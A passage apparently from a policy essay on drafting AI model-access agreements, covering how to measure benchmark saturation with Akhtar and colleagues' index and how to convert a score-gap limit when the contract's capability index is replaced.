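SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The saturation index approaches one when the difference is small compared with SE. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied reached that level.

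The formula needs care in a contract because the saturation index can depend heavily on how tasks are counted. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best scores 89.2, as in OpenAI's figures for ARC-AGI-2. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate their comparison. The test then counts as having ten tasks, which gives a standard error of 12 points and an index of 0.79, or highly saturated. Using all 100 tasks gives a standard error of 3.8 points and an index of 0.10, or barely saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of tasks across their 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks remained in the same saturation category.

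The index can also be high on a new test that is too hard. If the best model solves one task in 100 and the fifth-best solves none, the index is 0.90. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The test may become useful once models improve.

A workable trigger avoids both problems: "A test is saturated when the reference model scores above 80 per cent and leads the fifth-best model by less than 1.96 standard errors, in two successive measurements." 1.96 is the usual factor for 95 per cent confidence. In the example, with all 100 tasks counted, the limit is 7.4 points and the lead is 5.8, so the test would be due for replacement if the next measurement gave a similar result.

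This rule is needed even if the tasks are kept secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 were private. Larger benchmarks were less prone to saturation, so the panel should prefer replacement benchmarks with many tasks and refresh them regularly.

**Linking the successor.** LSTA, the US loan-market association, explains that the adjustment in the loan wording is meant to minimise the transfer of value between the parties when the new rate replaces the old one. The lender's agent adds the adjustment to the new interest rate. Adding the same number to both models' scores would leave the gap between them unchanged, so for a score gap the panel has to multiply the limit by a conversion factor instead.

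The parties can estimate a conversion factor between two indices from models scored on both, but the factor depends on which models they use. If they had to move from the ECI to CAISI's scale, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would give 48 CAISI points per ECI point, so the seven-point limit would become about 340. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would give 71 points and a limit of about 490, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 would give a limit of only 240. The supplier would choose Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, because that pair would allow it about twice the lead that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 would.

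The agreement should therefore name the conversion method before the switch, such as a line fitted through every model that has recent scores on both indices. Fitting that line to the four models this reference compares on both scales gives a limit of about 344 points. Four models are too few for a treaty, so the panel should run both indices side by side for several months before the old one ends. ARRC's wording also sets a minimum for the new interest rate. A lag term could similarly bar the switch from moving any model's access date by more than a month.

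While the panel prepares a successor index, the six-month backstop still applies under the earlier-of rule. The recipient temporarily loses its protection against fast progress, but it still receives each model on a known date. The later-of rule needs an extra sentence stating that the points condition lapses until a successor is ready. Otherwise, a supplier could refuse access for as long as the index is missing, because nobody could show that the gap had reached seven points.
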